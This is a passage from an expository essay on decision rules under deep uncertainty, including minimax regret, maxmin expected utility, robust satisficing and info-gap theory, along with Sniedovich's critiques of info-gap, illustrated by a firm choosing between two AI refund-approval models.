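Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing because the largest regret measures how far a choice could fall short of the best one. But they see no clear way to choose among the rules, and they allow that a different form of intelligence might one day find one. In their account, intelligence matters for drawing up a realistic list of states. If the list is too short, good options look dominated, meaning some alternative seems at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If it is too long, the chooser keeps options they should have discarded.

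In the refund table, removing state 3 leaves Model C ahead in every remaining state, so the firm would discard Model S before applying any rule. The firm could instead keep state 3 and add a fourth state, in which Model C approves thousands of fraudulent claims and loses 500 while Model S still earns 30. Model C's largest regret would then rise to 530 in both cases, and its share under the splitting formula would fall to 40/570, or 7%. Neither maximin nor minimax regret can discount the new state for being improbable, so the firm can only leave it off the list or let it dominate the decision.

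Adding a state can also hurt the steadier model. Model S is so predictable that fraudsters might learn exactly which claims it approves and submit only those. If Model S lost 50 in that state and Model C earned 10, the maximin choice in case A would change from Model S to Model C.

### Dependence on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can still change the regrets of the other options. Suppose that in case A the firm can also get Model T, which a supplier trained on the competitor's products. Model T earns 20 in states 1 and 2 and 90 in state 3. The results of Models C and S stay the same, but their regrets change.

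| Regret in case A, with Model T available | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Model S | 40 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Model T | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Adding Model T to the options changes the minimax regret choice from Model C to Model S. The firm doesn't use Model T in either case, so it is hard to see why its availability should matter. A supplier could exploit this by putting Model T on the market just to sell more of Model S.

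A defender of the regret rule can reply that regret measures what the firm stands to miss, and adding Model T changes that. Without Model T, choosing Model C could leave the firm at most 10 worse off than the best available choice, but with Model T available, the gap could be 70. The defender could also cite Manski's preference for judging decision rules by their consequences rather than by axioms, since the demand for consistency across menus is itself an axiom.

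The reply explains why the numbers change, but it doesn't fully justify the switch. Model T is so good in state 3 that both other models now have their largest regret there, and Model S beats Model C by 10 in that state. Model C's lead of 40 in state 1, which determined the choice before, no longer affects it. At a minimum, a firm that uses minimax regret needs to include every model it could really deploy and exclude any it couldn't.

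This example is less strange if the firm can divide requests among all three models. Under minimax regret, it then sends about 53% to Model C, 47% to Model T and none to Model S, for a largest regret of 37.3. Including Model T still leads the firm to drop Model S, but Model T now handles some of the requests.

### Milnor's axioms

Maximin's ranking of two models doesn't depend on which other models are available, because each model's worst case stays the same. Its fault is that it ignores every payoff except the worst. If Model C earned 30 in state 3, it would match Model S there and beat it in the other two states, yet maximin would rate the two models equal.

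The mathematician John Milnor showed that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, examined the axioms behind several such rules, and the version published in 1954 established that no rule can satisfy all of the attractive ones. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a similar result with five conditions:

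- Adding an option to the menu doesn't change how the other options compare.
- If two options differ only in that their results in two states are swapped, and neither state is more probable, the options are equally good.
- Splitting a state into two identical states makes no difference.
- An option that is at least as good in every state and better in some state is preferable.
- Preferences are transitive.

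Gustafsson's proof needs only three options.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If X and Y are the only options and 2a and 2b are treated as a single state, X and Y are equally good, because they differ only by a swap between the two states. Splitting the second state doesn't change this, and neither does adding Z. Y and Z are also equally good, because they differ only by a swap between states 1 and 2b. By transitivity, X and Z must be equally good. But Z matches X in two states and beats it in 2a, so Z should be preferable.

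Every rule therefore violates at least one condition. Minimax regret violates the first and, in some problems, the fourth. Maximin violates the fourth. Treating all states as equally likely violates the third, so the refund firm shouldn't base its probabilities on the number of columns. Leximin, a modified version of maximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on. It satisfies the fourth condition but violates the third.

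These faults aren't equally serious for a deployer. A firm can avoid the fourth by discarding dominated models before it applies a rule, and Dominitz and Manski report near-complete agreement on that step. The firm has no equally easy way to avoid menu dependence.

The theorem also applies only when the chooser has no probabilities. The proof requires state 1 to be neither more nor less probable than state 2, and then neither more nor less probable than half of state 2. Someone with probabilities would reject one of those steps. Expected value also satisfies all five conditions, as long as every state has some chance of occurring. So a firm with defensible probabilities, even rough ones, has a good reason to use them.

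### Compromises with expected value

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, offer a rule for people who have some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one set. The chooser keeps every set of probabilities that seems admissible, works out each option's expected utility under all of them, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest:

value of m = min over P of (expected utility of m under P)

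With only one admissible set of probabilities, this is ordinary expected utility. If every possible set is admissible, it becomes maximin.

This example again treats money as utility. The firm can only place the probability of state 3 between 0.1 and 0.4, with state 2 at 0.2. Both models have their lowest expected value when the probability of state 3 is 0.4. In case B, that value is 20 for Model C and 47 for Model S, so a firm following the rule chooses Model S, whereas expected value alone gave no answer. In case A, the lowest values are 60 for Model C and 47 for Model S, so the firm chooses Model C.

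The rule also fits the choices most people make in Ellsberg's urn problem, which no single set of probabilities can explain. Suppose the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two-thirds. A $100 bet on red is worth $33 on average, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67, while a bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as $33. Under the rule, red is the better bet in the first pair and black or yellow is the better bet in the second, which is how most people choose.

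Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule by weakening one axiom of expected utility and adding another. The standard independence axiom says that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. They require this only when the third option has the same result in every state. The added axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. This resembles Manski's argument for diversification, but splitting cases between the two models at this refund desk has no advantage under the rule, because both models do worst under the same probabilities.

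A simpler version needs only one estimate of the probabilities and a number e between 0 and 1 for how much the firm distrusts it:

value of m = (1 − e) × expected value + e × worst case

This is a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The admissible probabilities are all those that put a weight of 1 − e on the firm's estimate and a weight of e on anything whatever. In case B, with the earlier expected values of 74 and 56, the two models score

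- Model C: 74(1 − e) − 80e = 74 − 154e
- Model S: 56(1 − e) + 30e = 56 − 26e

Model S scores higher once e exceeds 18/128, or about 0.14. In case A, Model C scores 84 − 64e, so Model S scores higher only if e exceeds 0.74. A firm would have to distrust its estimate strongly to choose the steadier model when failure does little damage, but only mildly when failure does serious damage.

The firm cannot determine e from data, but it can translate e into a probability. State 3 is the worst state for both models in this table, so setting e at 0.14 has the same effect as raising the probability of State 3 from 0.1 to about 0.23, and the firm could have used the higher probability from the start. This does not work when the models have different worst states, as in the table where fraudsters exploit Model S. The rule then puts extra weight on a different state for each model, and there may be no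 single set of probabilities that reproduces its choices.

Regret allows a similar compromise. Manski mentions rules that minimise the largest average regret over a range of probabilities. One way to do this is to compare each model's expected value with the better of the two expected values under the same probabilities. In case B, with the probability of state 3 between 0.1 and 0.4, Model C falls behind by at most 27 and Model S by at most 18, so the firm should choose Model S. If it can split its requests, it should send 40% to Model C, which reduces the largest gap to 10.8. That share is higher than the 27% from the plain regret rule because the firm has now ruled out state 3 being certain.

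## Satisficing and the info-gap method

A deployer may only need the refund desk to bring in enough each month to cover a loan payment, rather than the best average, the best worst case or the smallest regret. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, which means aiming for a result that is good enough rather than the best. He argued that people and animals satisfice because they lack the information and computing power to find the best option.

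The critical requirement is the lowest result the deployer will accept. Suppose that in case A, where failures cost little, the refund firm needs 25 a month (again in thousands of dollars). Model S earns at least that in all three states, while Model C earns only 20 in state 3. If the firm instead needs 58, Model C meets the requirement in states 1 and 2, but Model S does so only in state 1.

| Requirement in case A | States in which Model C meets it | States in which Model S meets it | Favoured model |
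|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Above 20, up to 30 | 2 | 3 | Model S |
| Above 30, up to 55 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Above 55, up to 60 | 2 | 1 | Model C |
| Above 60, up to 100 | 1 | 0 | Model C |

So Model S, the steadier model, suits a firm with modest needs. A firm that needs more than Model S can earn even in a good month has to use Model C and rely on conditions staying favorable.

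In case B, where failure causes a large loss, the favoured model changes only for low requirements. Satisficing now favours Model S for any requirement above −80 and up to 30. At a requirement of 25 the choice stays the same, even though Model C now falls short by 105 in state 3 instead of 5. Satisficing ignores the size of a shortfall, so a firm that cares about the size has to account for it when setting the requirement.

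Simon's version of satisficing was a search method. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound, looks at apples one at a time and buys the first that qualifies. A firm could test models this way, but the result would depend on the order in which it tested them. The same paper questions whether the method suits institutions well. A shopper can easily settle on a standard, but a firm's finance and customer service departments may disagree about what counts as satisfactory. The stakes also tend to be higher for institutions, so they should take more time to decide.

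### Robust satisficing

Simon's argument depends on the limits of the person choosing. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that satisficing can be right even for someone with unlimited computing power, because the probabilities needed for a full calculation may not be available. They recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions.

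Their main example is a student choosing a college. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores and add them up. But the student may be wrong about the biology department, about how much biology will matter in two years, and about what it will feel like to study there. The college with the highest total may not be the one that stays acceptable if those guesses are wrong. Someone saving for retirement can likewise ask which investments have the highest expected return or which would produce a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, and the answers may well differ.

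Schwartz and colleagues present this as a standard of rationality and not just a shortcut for busy people, though they admit that the line is hard to draw. If enough effort could uncover the missing probabilities, robust satisficing is only a practical substitute for maximising utility. It becomes the proper standard only where no amount of effort would help. The refund firm could find the probabilities with enough effort because it has ten years of records. A firm entering a new market with a new model may have no way to find them, at least until it has run a trial.

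Zeelenberg (2015) suggested in *Robust Satisficing via Regret Minimization* that people may satisfice robustly in everyday life by trying to avoid regret. As formal rules, robust satisficing and minimax regret can favour different models. In case A, minimax regret favours Model C, while robust satisficing with a requirement of 25 favours Model S.

Public planners have a more elaborate version called Robust Decision Making. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it around 2000 for problems such as climate policy. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how it works. Analysts build a computer model of the problem, list some strategies and run each through a large number of possible futures. They look for common features among the futures where a strategy fails, use these to design better strategies, and repeat the process.

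In one early application, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. A deployer could similarly run both models on simulated months with different mixes of customers, products and fraud. If Model C's bad months nearly all involved the competitor's products, the firm could send those requests to clerks, which might work better than using either model alone.

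Lempert and colleagues say the method shows decision-makers the main trade-offs, and they accept that expected value is the right guide when probabilities are well established. Under deep uncertainty, however, they also recommend seeking strategies that perform reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this recommendation.

### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

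The case for robustness starts from the fact that a policy that is best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence also allows. Mogensen and Thorstad think this counts against some cautious rules too. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule judges each option only by the admissible probabilities that are worst for it. If two tax policies do equally well when markets work perfectly and equally badly when markets fail severely, a rule that considers only those extremes can miss that one policy does much better in between.

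As with Doss-Gollin's dike, the problem is that counting the futures in which an option succeeds is much like assigning probabilities to those futures. Mogensen and Thorstad cite a precursor of the method, published in 1972 by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who acknowledged that their measure of robustness gave the same answers as treating all futures as equally probable and valuing a success at 1 and a failure at 0.

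This doesn't matter for Models C and S in the refund table. Both do worse in state 2 than in state 1, and worse still in state 3, so for any requirement, one model succeeds in every state where the other does. At a requirement of 25, Model S is at least as likely as Model C to succeed under every possible set of probabilities, so no counting is needed.

It does matter for Model T, which earned 20 in states 1 and 2 and 90 in state 3. At a requirement of 58 in case A, Model C succeeds in two states and Model T in one. But the answer again changes if the firm splits state 3 into new products, new refund terms and new languages, because Model T then succeeds in three states and Model C still in two.

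An analyst could instead count the sets of probabilities under which an option has an acceptable expected value. Leonard Savage objected to this too. Someone who thinks the probability of state 3 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 should average the two and give state 3 a probability of 0.2. If the weights on the sets of probabilities are themselves probabilities, averaging produces the single figure that the firm said it didn't have.

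Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the weighted items is the true one. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is limited, the correct state of mind is imprecise and no single probability captures it. On that view no member of the set is "the right one", so a measure of how much of the set favours an option isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because people who work on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also doesn't help an analyst who counts futures, since exactly one future will happen.

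### Approval voting

Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that robustness and satisficing are separate ideas. Martin Starr's older domain criterion, for example, picks the option that is best under the largest share of possible probabilities, so it favors robustness without satisficing. Someone who recommends satisficing has to explain why "good enough under most probabilities" is a better test than "best under most probabilities".

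Simon's reasons don't apply here, because all the strategies are available at once and nobody is searching through them one by one. Mogensen and Thorstad also don't rely on the philosopher Michael Slote, who held that a person may rationally choose a satisfactory result while knowing that a better one is available without any sacrifice. Robust satisficing can avoid that conclusion if it is only a first filter. If the requirement in case A is 15, for instance, both models meet it in every state, and the firm can then choose between them on other grounds.

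Their own defence treats each admissible set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, as in most public elections, while under robust satisficing each voter approves every option that is good enough, as in approval voting. Single-vote elections are open to vote-splitting, in which similar candidates take votes from each other and a less popular one wins.

Case B of the refund desk example shows the effect. Suppose state 2 has a probability of 0.2 and the probability of state 3 can be anything from 0 to 0.4, weighted uniformly. Model C has a higher expected value than Model S when the probability of state 3 is below 0.22, which is 55% of the range, so Starr's rule picks Model C. The supplier then offers a second version of Model C with slightly more cautious instructions, which earns 99, 60 and −74 in the three states. The original is now best over 28.6%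 of the range, the cautious version over 27.7% and Model S over 43.7%. Starr's rule therefore picks Model S, although Model S hasn't improved and one of the two versions of Model C is still best over most of the range.

With approval voting and a required average of 50, Model S gets 75% and Model C gets 58%, and adding the cautious version changes neither figure. Deployers face this problem constantly, because every change of prompt or setting creates another option nearly identical to an existing one.

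The protection depends on a fixed requirement. Users of Robust Decision Making usually call a result satisfactory if its regret is small, but regret depends on which other options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding vote-splitting, and add that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a law that costs the firm 100 whichever model it uses, both models have zero regret, yet a firm with 70 in reserve would close.

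This defence shows only that satisficing has an advantage over Starr's rule. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that another voting system with no threshold might be better than both, and they regard this possibility as the strongest obstacle to their argument.

### Building an info-gap model

Schwartz and colleagues have a different answer to the objection that robustness needs probabilities. Suppose one college has three biologists in the student's field and another has only one. The first college can lose more of them before the student's plans are ruined, and we can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave. Robustness here means how much can go wrong before the plans fail, not a count of possible futures.

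Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, built info-gap decision theory on this idea. The name refers to the gap between what the chooser knows and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. The method has four ingredients, which the refund firm can supply as follows.

The info-gap method starts with a best estimate. The firm expects conditions to match its tests, so it estimates that Model C will earn 100 a month and Model S will earn 60.

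Around the estimate it places a family of sets, each containing the results that are possible if the error is no larger than a given size, h. Ben-Haim calls h the horizon of uncertainty. The firm has known Model S for years and Model C for weeks, so it judges that Model C's figure could be off by four times as much. If c and s are the actual results of the two models, then

U(h) = all pairs (c, s) with |c − 100| ≤ 40h and |s − 60| ≤ 10h

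At h = 0, each model's set contains only its best estimate. At h = 1, Model C could earn anything from 60 to 140 and Model S anything from 50 to 70. As h grows, each model's set expands and still contains all its sets for smaller h. The firm doesn't say how large h is, and it assigns no probabilities to the values inside the sets. The figures 40 and 10 were standard deviations in the optimizer's curse example, but here they only set how fast each model's possible error grows with h.

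Next comes the critical requirement, r. The last ingredient is the robustness function, which gives the largest error at which a model is still sure to meet the requirement:

robustness(m, r) = the largest h for which the worst result of m in U(h) is at least r

Model C is sure to earn at least 100 − 40h, and Model S at least 60 − 10h. Setting each amount equal to the requirement r and solving for h gives a robustness of (100 − r)/40 for Model C and (60 − r)/10 for Model S. A model's robustness is zero if r exceeds its estimate.

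| Requirement | Robustness of Model C | Robustness of Model S | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.75 | 0 | Model C |
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Model C |
| 46.7 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Equal |
| 30 | 1.75 | 3.0 | Model S |
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | Model S |

Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, stresses two features that all such calculations share. First, robustness falls as the requirement rises, so a deployer can make a plan more robust only by requiring less. Second, a model has no robustness when the requirement equals its predicted result. If the firm's budget depends on Model C earning the predicted 100, any unfavourable error will leave the firm short. Ben-Haim concludes that predicted results alone are a poor basis for choosing between designs when the predictions may be badly wrong.

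The choice still involves maximising something. Moshe Sniedovich, a critic of info-gap, argues in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* that the contrast with optimising is therefore a non-issue. Ben-Haim accepts that both approaches may optimise in the mathematical sense, but says they differ in what the chooser expects from the result.

### The innovation dilemma

The two robustness curves cross at h = 1.33, where both models are sure to earn at least 46.7. A firm that needs more than 46.7 should choose Model C, and one that needs less should choose Model S. At a requirement of 50, Model C has a robustness of 1.25 and Model S has 1.0. At a requirement of 30, Model S has 3.0 and Model C has 1.75. Counting states in case A couldn't separate the models at a requirement of 50, because each met it in two states.

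Ben-Haim calls such a choice an innovation dilemma, in which one option looks clearly better than the familiar one but is much more uncertain. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) gives examples that include vaccination programmes and genetically engineered seed. The chooser has to change if the familiar option clearly can't meet the need, but has no reason to if it comfortably can. Ben-Haim concludes that no standing policy, whether "always try to improve" or "leave it alone if it works", is right for everyone.

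The 2016 paper gives an engineering example. A drilled hole concentrates stress in a metal plate, and irregularities in the hole's edge make this worse. An engineer can leave the hole as drilled or polish it. The unpolished hole should be almost perfectly round, with a predicted stress factor of 2.0, but it may have fine blemishes. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly off-round, which raises the predicted factor to 2.9. The robustness curves cross at 3.3. An engineer who must keep the factor below 3.3 should leave the hole unpolished, and one who can accept a higher factor should polish it, even though polishing gives the worse prediction.

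The amount a firm needs from a model can therefore matter as much as the model's reliability, so the firm has to choose its requirement carefully. Suppose it wants 50 a month but would close if it lost more than 70. A requirement of 50 favours Model C, while a requirement of −70 favours Model S, by 13 to 4.25. Info-gap doesn't determine which threshold the firm should use. I expect most firms to put survival first, but if both models are very unlikely to ruin it, a firm could reasonably use the profit target.

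The choice also depends on the widths of the sets. The calculation so far used widths of 40 and 10 in both cases, so it ignored how much a failure costs. The firm could instead set the widths so that state 3 lies at h = 3 for both models. Model S's width would still be 10, but Model C's would be 26.7 in case A and 60 in case B. The curves would then cross at a benefit of 36 in case A and 52 in case B. With a requirement of 50, the firm should choose Model C in case A and Model S in case B, where a failure costs more.

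Maximin and info-gap can give different answers even with the same sets. Suppose the firm knows that h is at most 2. Model C's worst result is then 20 and Model S's is 40, so maximin picks Model S. With a requirement of 50, info-gap still picks Model C, because Model C can tolerate more error before falling short. Ben-Haim explains that the rules use different information. Maximin requires a limit on how bad things could get, whereas info-gap requires a minimum acceptable result, and a deployer may be surer of one than of the other. But if the firm believes that h could reach 2, neither model is sure to earn 50, and Model S has the smaller worst-case shortfall.

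### Favourable surprises

Errors can also be in the deployer's favour. Ben-Haim's measure of this is opportuneness, the smallest error at which a result much better than expected becomes possible:

opportuneness(m, w) = the smallest h for which the best result of m in U(h) is at least w

Here w is the hoped-for windfall, and a low figure is good because a small surprise would be enough to reach it. For a windfall of 120, Model C needs an error of only 0.5, while Model S needs 6, because the uncertainty that makes Model C risky also makes the windfall easier to reach.

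Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness mainly to support a robustness analysis. If the firm's requirement is 46.7, the models are equally robust and opportuneness breaks the tie in favor of Model C. At a requirement of 45, Model S is slightly more robust (1.5 versus 1.375), but a firm might reasonably choose Model C for the chance of a much better month. It would have less reason to choose Model C at a requirement of 30, where Model S is more robust by 1.25.

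*Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness* (Ben-Haim, 2026) has since applied the same pair of measures to statements. Intelligence analysts want their assertions to be both informative and reliable, and the paper identifies general conditions under which more of one means less of the other. Its hypothetical, qualitative example is whether and when China will invade Taiwan. A prediction that names a year is more informative to a government than "eventually", but it is easier to get wrong.

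A firm's forecasts about its models have the same property. "Model C will earn at least 90" is useful to a finance department, but it is guaranteed to hold only for errors up to 0.25. "Model C will earn at least 20" holds for errors up to 2 but is much less useful for planning. In Ben-Haim's analysis of assertions, an assertion is opportune if a little more evidence could make it far more informative. Under this definition, robustness and opportuneness improve or worsen together as informativeness changes. In the choice between Models C and S at a requirement of 30, by contrast, one model is more robust and the other more opportune.

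### Robustness as a stand-in for probability

A deployer presumably wants to know which model is more likely to meet its requirement. Ben-Haim claims that in many situations the option with greater info-gap robustness is also more likely to succeed, even though robustness is not a probability. Where this holds, a deployer could choose the model more likely to meet its requirement without knowing either model's probability of doing so.

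In the simplest case, one option has a certain result. Suppose Model S earned exactly 60 every month. If the firm needs 50, Model S is sure to succeed, so Model C can't have a better chance. If the firm needs 70, Model S is sure to fail, and Model C is at least as likely to succeed. The firm can therefore pick an option at least as good as the other without knowing the probabilities for Model C. Ben-Haim argues that this reasoning often extends to cases where the familiar option is merely less uncertain. That extension needs conditions, since the real Model S can drop to 30.

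Suppose a single number, q, measures how far conditions have moved from the tests, and each unit of change lowers Model C's performance by 40 and Model S's by 10. With a requirement of 30, Model C succeeds as long as q is no more than 1.75, and Model S succeeds as long as q is no more than 3. Model S therefore succeeds whenever Model C does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probabilities for q. This argument works because both models depend on the same quantity and do steadily worse as it grows.

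The models may instead have separate errors, as they do in the sets U(h). *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) proves a theorem that covers this case. The theorem requires that the outcome depend on one uncertain number, which may combine many underlying uncertainties, and that the outcome only rise or only fall as that number rises. Given this and some technical conditions, robustness and probability of success rank two options in the same order if and only if the info-gap sets and the true probabilities are what Ben-Haim calls coherent, which roughly means that the sets reflect how the real uncertainty differs between the options. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) contains a published version of the theorem, with applications to animal foraging and finance.

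When errors are normally distributed, coherence depends on getting their relative size about right. If the standard deviations are actually 40 for Model C and 10 for Model S, then at a requirement of 50, Model C has an 89% chance of success and Model S has an 84% chance. Choosing by robustness gives Model C, the likelier to succeed. But if Model C's standard deviation is actually 60, its chance falls to 80%, and choosing by robustness still gives Model C even though Model S is now more likely to succeed.

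Model C is more likely to meet a requirement of 50 only if its errors are less than five times as large as Model S's. For a requirement of 30, the limit is about 2.3 times. The firm assumed a ratio of 4, so a fairly large mistake in that ratio would not change its choice of Model S at 30, but a small one could change its choice of Model C at 50. A deployer still has to judge how uncertain the models are relative to each other, but doing so requires much less than a full set of probabilities.

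Ben-Haim says that the two rankings can disagree and cites work showing that agreement is guaranteed only under very strict conditions. Ben-Haim also suggests that selection can produce coherent sets without anyone knowing the probabilities. Animals and firms whose sets happen to match the real uncertainty survive more often, so over time the surviving habits tend to be coherent, even if nobody planned them. This may explain how animals forage, but it is not much help to a firm choosing a model that came out six weeks ago, because selection has not had time to weed out firms that misjudge the model's errors. That firm would do better to run both models on several dissimilar batches of old requests and see how much more Model C's results vary.

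## Formal objections to info-gap and the replies

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, info-gap's most persistent critic, thinks its robustness figure measures much less than its users believe. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the robustness model is an old measure called the radius of stability, that it is a special case of maximin, and that it covers only values near a single estimate. Ben-Haim would lose a claim to originality if the measure is old, but the refund firm could still use it. The last objection is more serious for the firm, because a measure that covers too little could lead it to choose the wrong model.

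Ben-Haim himself raised the question of originality when he described info-gap in his main book as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) quotes this passage and points out that neither edition of the book mentions maximin.

### The radius of stability

Engineers often need to know how far a system can move from its normal settings before it breaks down. The radius of stability measures this as the largest distance from the normal settings within which the system works at every setting. "Stability" here means that the system does what its users require, not that an AI model behaves consistently. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, collects uses of the term from 1957 onwards, in work on stars, numerical formulas, and the strain that an engineering or economic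 system can take.

Let B(h) be the ball of radius h around the normal setting, and let P(m) be the set of settings at which system m works. Then

radius(m) = the largest h for which every u in B(h) belongs to P(m)

Info-gap robustness, with its expanding sets U(h) and critical requirement r, is

robustness(m, r) = the largest h for which every u in U(h) gives m a result of at least r

Sniedovich's *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* proves by a single substitution that info-gap robustness is a radius of stability. If P(m) is the set of values u at which m earns at least r, and the balls are the sets U(h), the two definitions are the same. For example, Model S's robustness of 3.0 at a requirement of 30 is also its radius of stability.

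The proof is correct, and it settles most of the argument about originality. Sniedovich also regards Ben-Haim's opportuneness as a known concept, the radius of instability. The ecologists Mark Burgman and Helen Regan had argued that info-gap filled a gap in their field. Sniedovich (2014) replies in *Response to Burgman and Regan* that the older measure had filled any such gap decades earlier.

A deployer can reasonably dismiss this objection, because an old measure may be a good one. But its history is a reason for caution. According to Sniedovich, people have used the radius of stability for decades to study small disturbances around a known setting. Ben-Haim, however, recommends it when the central estimate may be badly wrong.

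### The equivalent maximin problem

To turn info-gap into a maximin problem, Sniedovich lets the chooser pick two things together, a model m and a horizon h. An imaginary opponent then picks the most damaging u in U(h). The payoff is measured in units of h instead of money:

payoff(m, h, u) = h if m earns at least r at u, and 0 otherwise

The maximin problem is to find

max over m and h of (min over u in U(h) of payoff(m, h, u))

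Suppose first that the model is fixed. If h is no larger than the model's robustness, the opponent can't find a failure anywhere in U(h), so the payoff is h. If h is larger, the opponent finds a failure and the payoff drops to 0. The best h is therefore the model's robustness, and the best model is the one with the greatest robustness, which is also the info-gap choice.

With a requirement of 50, the firm could pick Model C with h = 1.25. The model's worst result is then 100 − 40 × 1.25 = 50, which just meets the requirement, so the payoff is 1.25. At h = 1.3 the worst result is 48 and the payoff is 0. The highest payoff with Model S is 1.0, so the firm picks Model C.

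This is consistent with the earlier example, even though maximin picked Model S there and info-gap picked Model C from the same sets. That example applied maximin to monthly earnings with h fixed at 2, whereas here the firm chooses h and tries to make it as large as possible. Sniedovich makes the same point about a 2008 paper in which Davidovitch and Ben-Haim compared the two approaches and concluded that they differ. In his view, they had compared two different worst-case problems, both in the maximin family.

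Belonging to that family means little by itself, since expected value would also belong if the payoff were defined as an option's expected value whatever the opponent did. Sniedovich's theorem is more informative because the opponent's move affects the payoff, and a single failure anywhere in U(h) reduces it to zero. Info-gap is therefore a worst-case method in a real sense, although Ben-Haim denies this in his books.

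Ben-Haim has criticised worst-case methods because preparing for the worst can be needlessly expensive, and because the worst case is usually rare and so poorly understood. Sniedovich replies that both criticisms must also apply to info-gap. That seems only half right. An info-gap user doesn't have to prepare for the worst imaginable month, because the requirement and the horizon limit what counts. But at any given horizon the method considers only the worst result, so failure in one tiny region counts as much as failure almost everywhere.

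### Searching outward from one estimate

That feature leads to the objection that matters most to a deployer. Info-gap starts at the estimate, moves outward and stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the answer.

Suppose the refund firm expects all its requests to be in English, but the true share in Portuguese could be anything from none to all. Let the error in that expectation run from 0 to 10, where each unit is a tenth of all requests. Model P meets the requirement while Portuguese requests are rare. It makes too many mistakes to meet it when their share is between 5% and 6%, because the firm's software automatically switches on a translation step only once the share passes 6%. Model E has no translator and misses the requirement whenever the share exceeds 10%.

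| | Errors at which it misses the requirement | Info-gap robustness | Share of the range in which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | Between 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Model E | Above 1 | 1.0 | 10% |

Info-gap picks Model E, which fails over nine-tenths of the range, because Model P's only failures happen to lie close to the estimate.

Calling this a plain mistake assumes that the length of a stretch of errors shows how likely or important it is. Suppose the firm has good reason to think that the Portuguese share will probably stay below 10%. Let a be the probability that the error is below 1, with that probability spread evenly over the stretch. Model P then fails with probability 0.1a and Model E with probability 1 − a, so Model E is safer if a exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%. If all shares are equally likely, a is only 10%, and Model P is far safer.

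So the example shows that the firm would choose Model E under info-gap in both situations, and that it can't tell from the robustness figures which situation it is in. The example doesn't prove that Model P is better.

Sniedovich's 2007 paper proves that once the full range of possible errors extends beyond the robustness of the best option, extending it further never changes the result. If the Portuguese share could not exceed 20%, Model P would succeed over 95% of the range and Model E over 50%, but their robustness would still be 0.5 and 1.0. Sniedovich calls the unexamined part of the range "No Man's Land".

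The split that info-gap recommends also depends on the estimates from which the search starts, so if those estimates are guesses, the split is a guess too. In the same paper, an investor divides money between two securities and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the recommended share for the first security is 60%, with a robustness of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the recommended split is equal and the robustness rises to 14.1. If the two estimates always add up to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 raises the first security's share from 0% to 100%.

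Sniedovich draws a dilemma from this. If the estimate is good, the uncertainty isn't severe and the firm doesn't need a special theory for it. If the estimate is poor, the firm has no reason to concentrate on the values near it. However, many real estimates fall between good and poor. For example, six weeks of trial results for Model C are better than a guess, even if nobody can say how much better.

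The objection also depends on whether a model can recover after its first failure. If both models depend on one measure of change and get steadily worse as it grows, they keep failing beyond that point, so the search misses nothing of interest. Model P is different because it recovers when the translator switches on. AI systems with several components, fallbacks and thresholds may well recover in similar ways.

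Sniedovich's usual remedy is to examine the whole range of possible errors, or a representative sample of it, as robust optimisation does. A simple worst-case rule wouldn't help here, because both models miss the requirement somewhere in that range. To prefer Model P, the firm has to measure the share of the range in which each model meets the requirement. As with Doss-Gollin's dike, that measure works much like a set of probabilities.

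### Ben-Haim's replies

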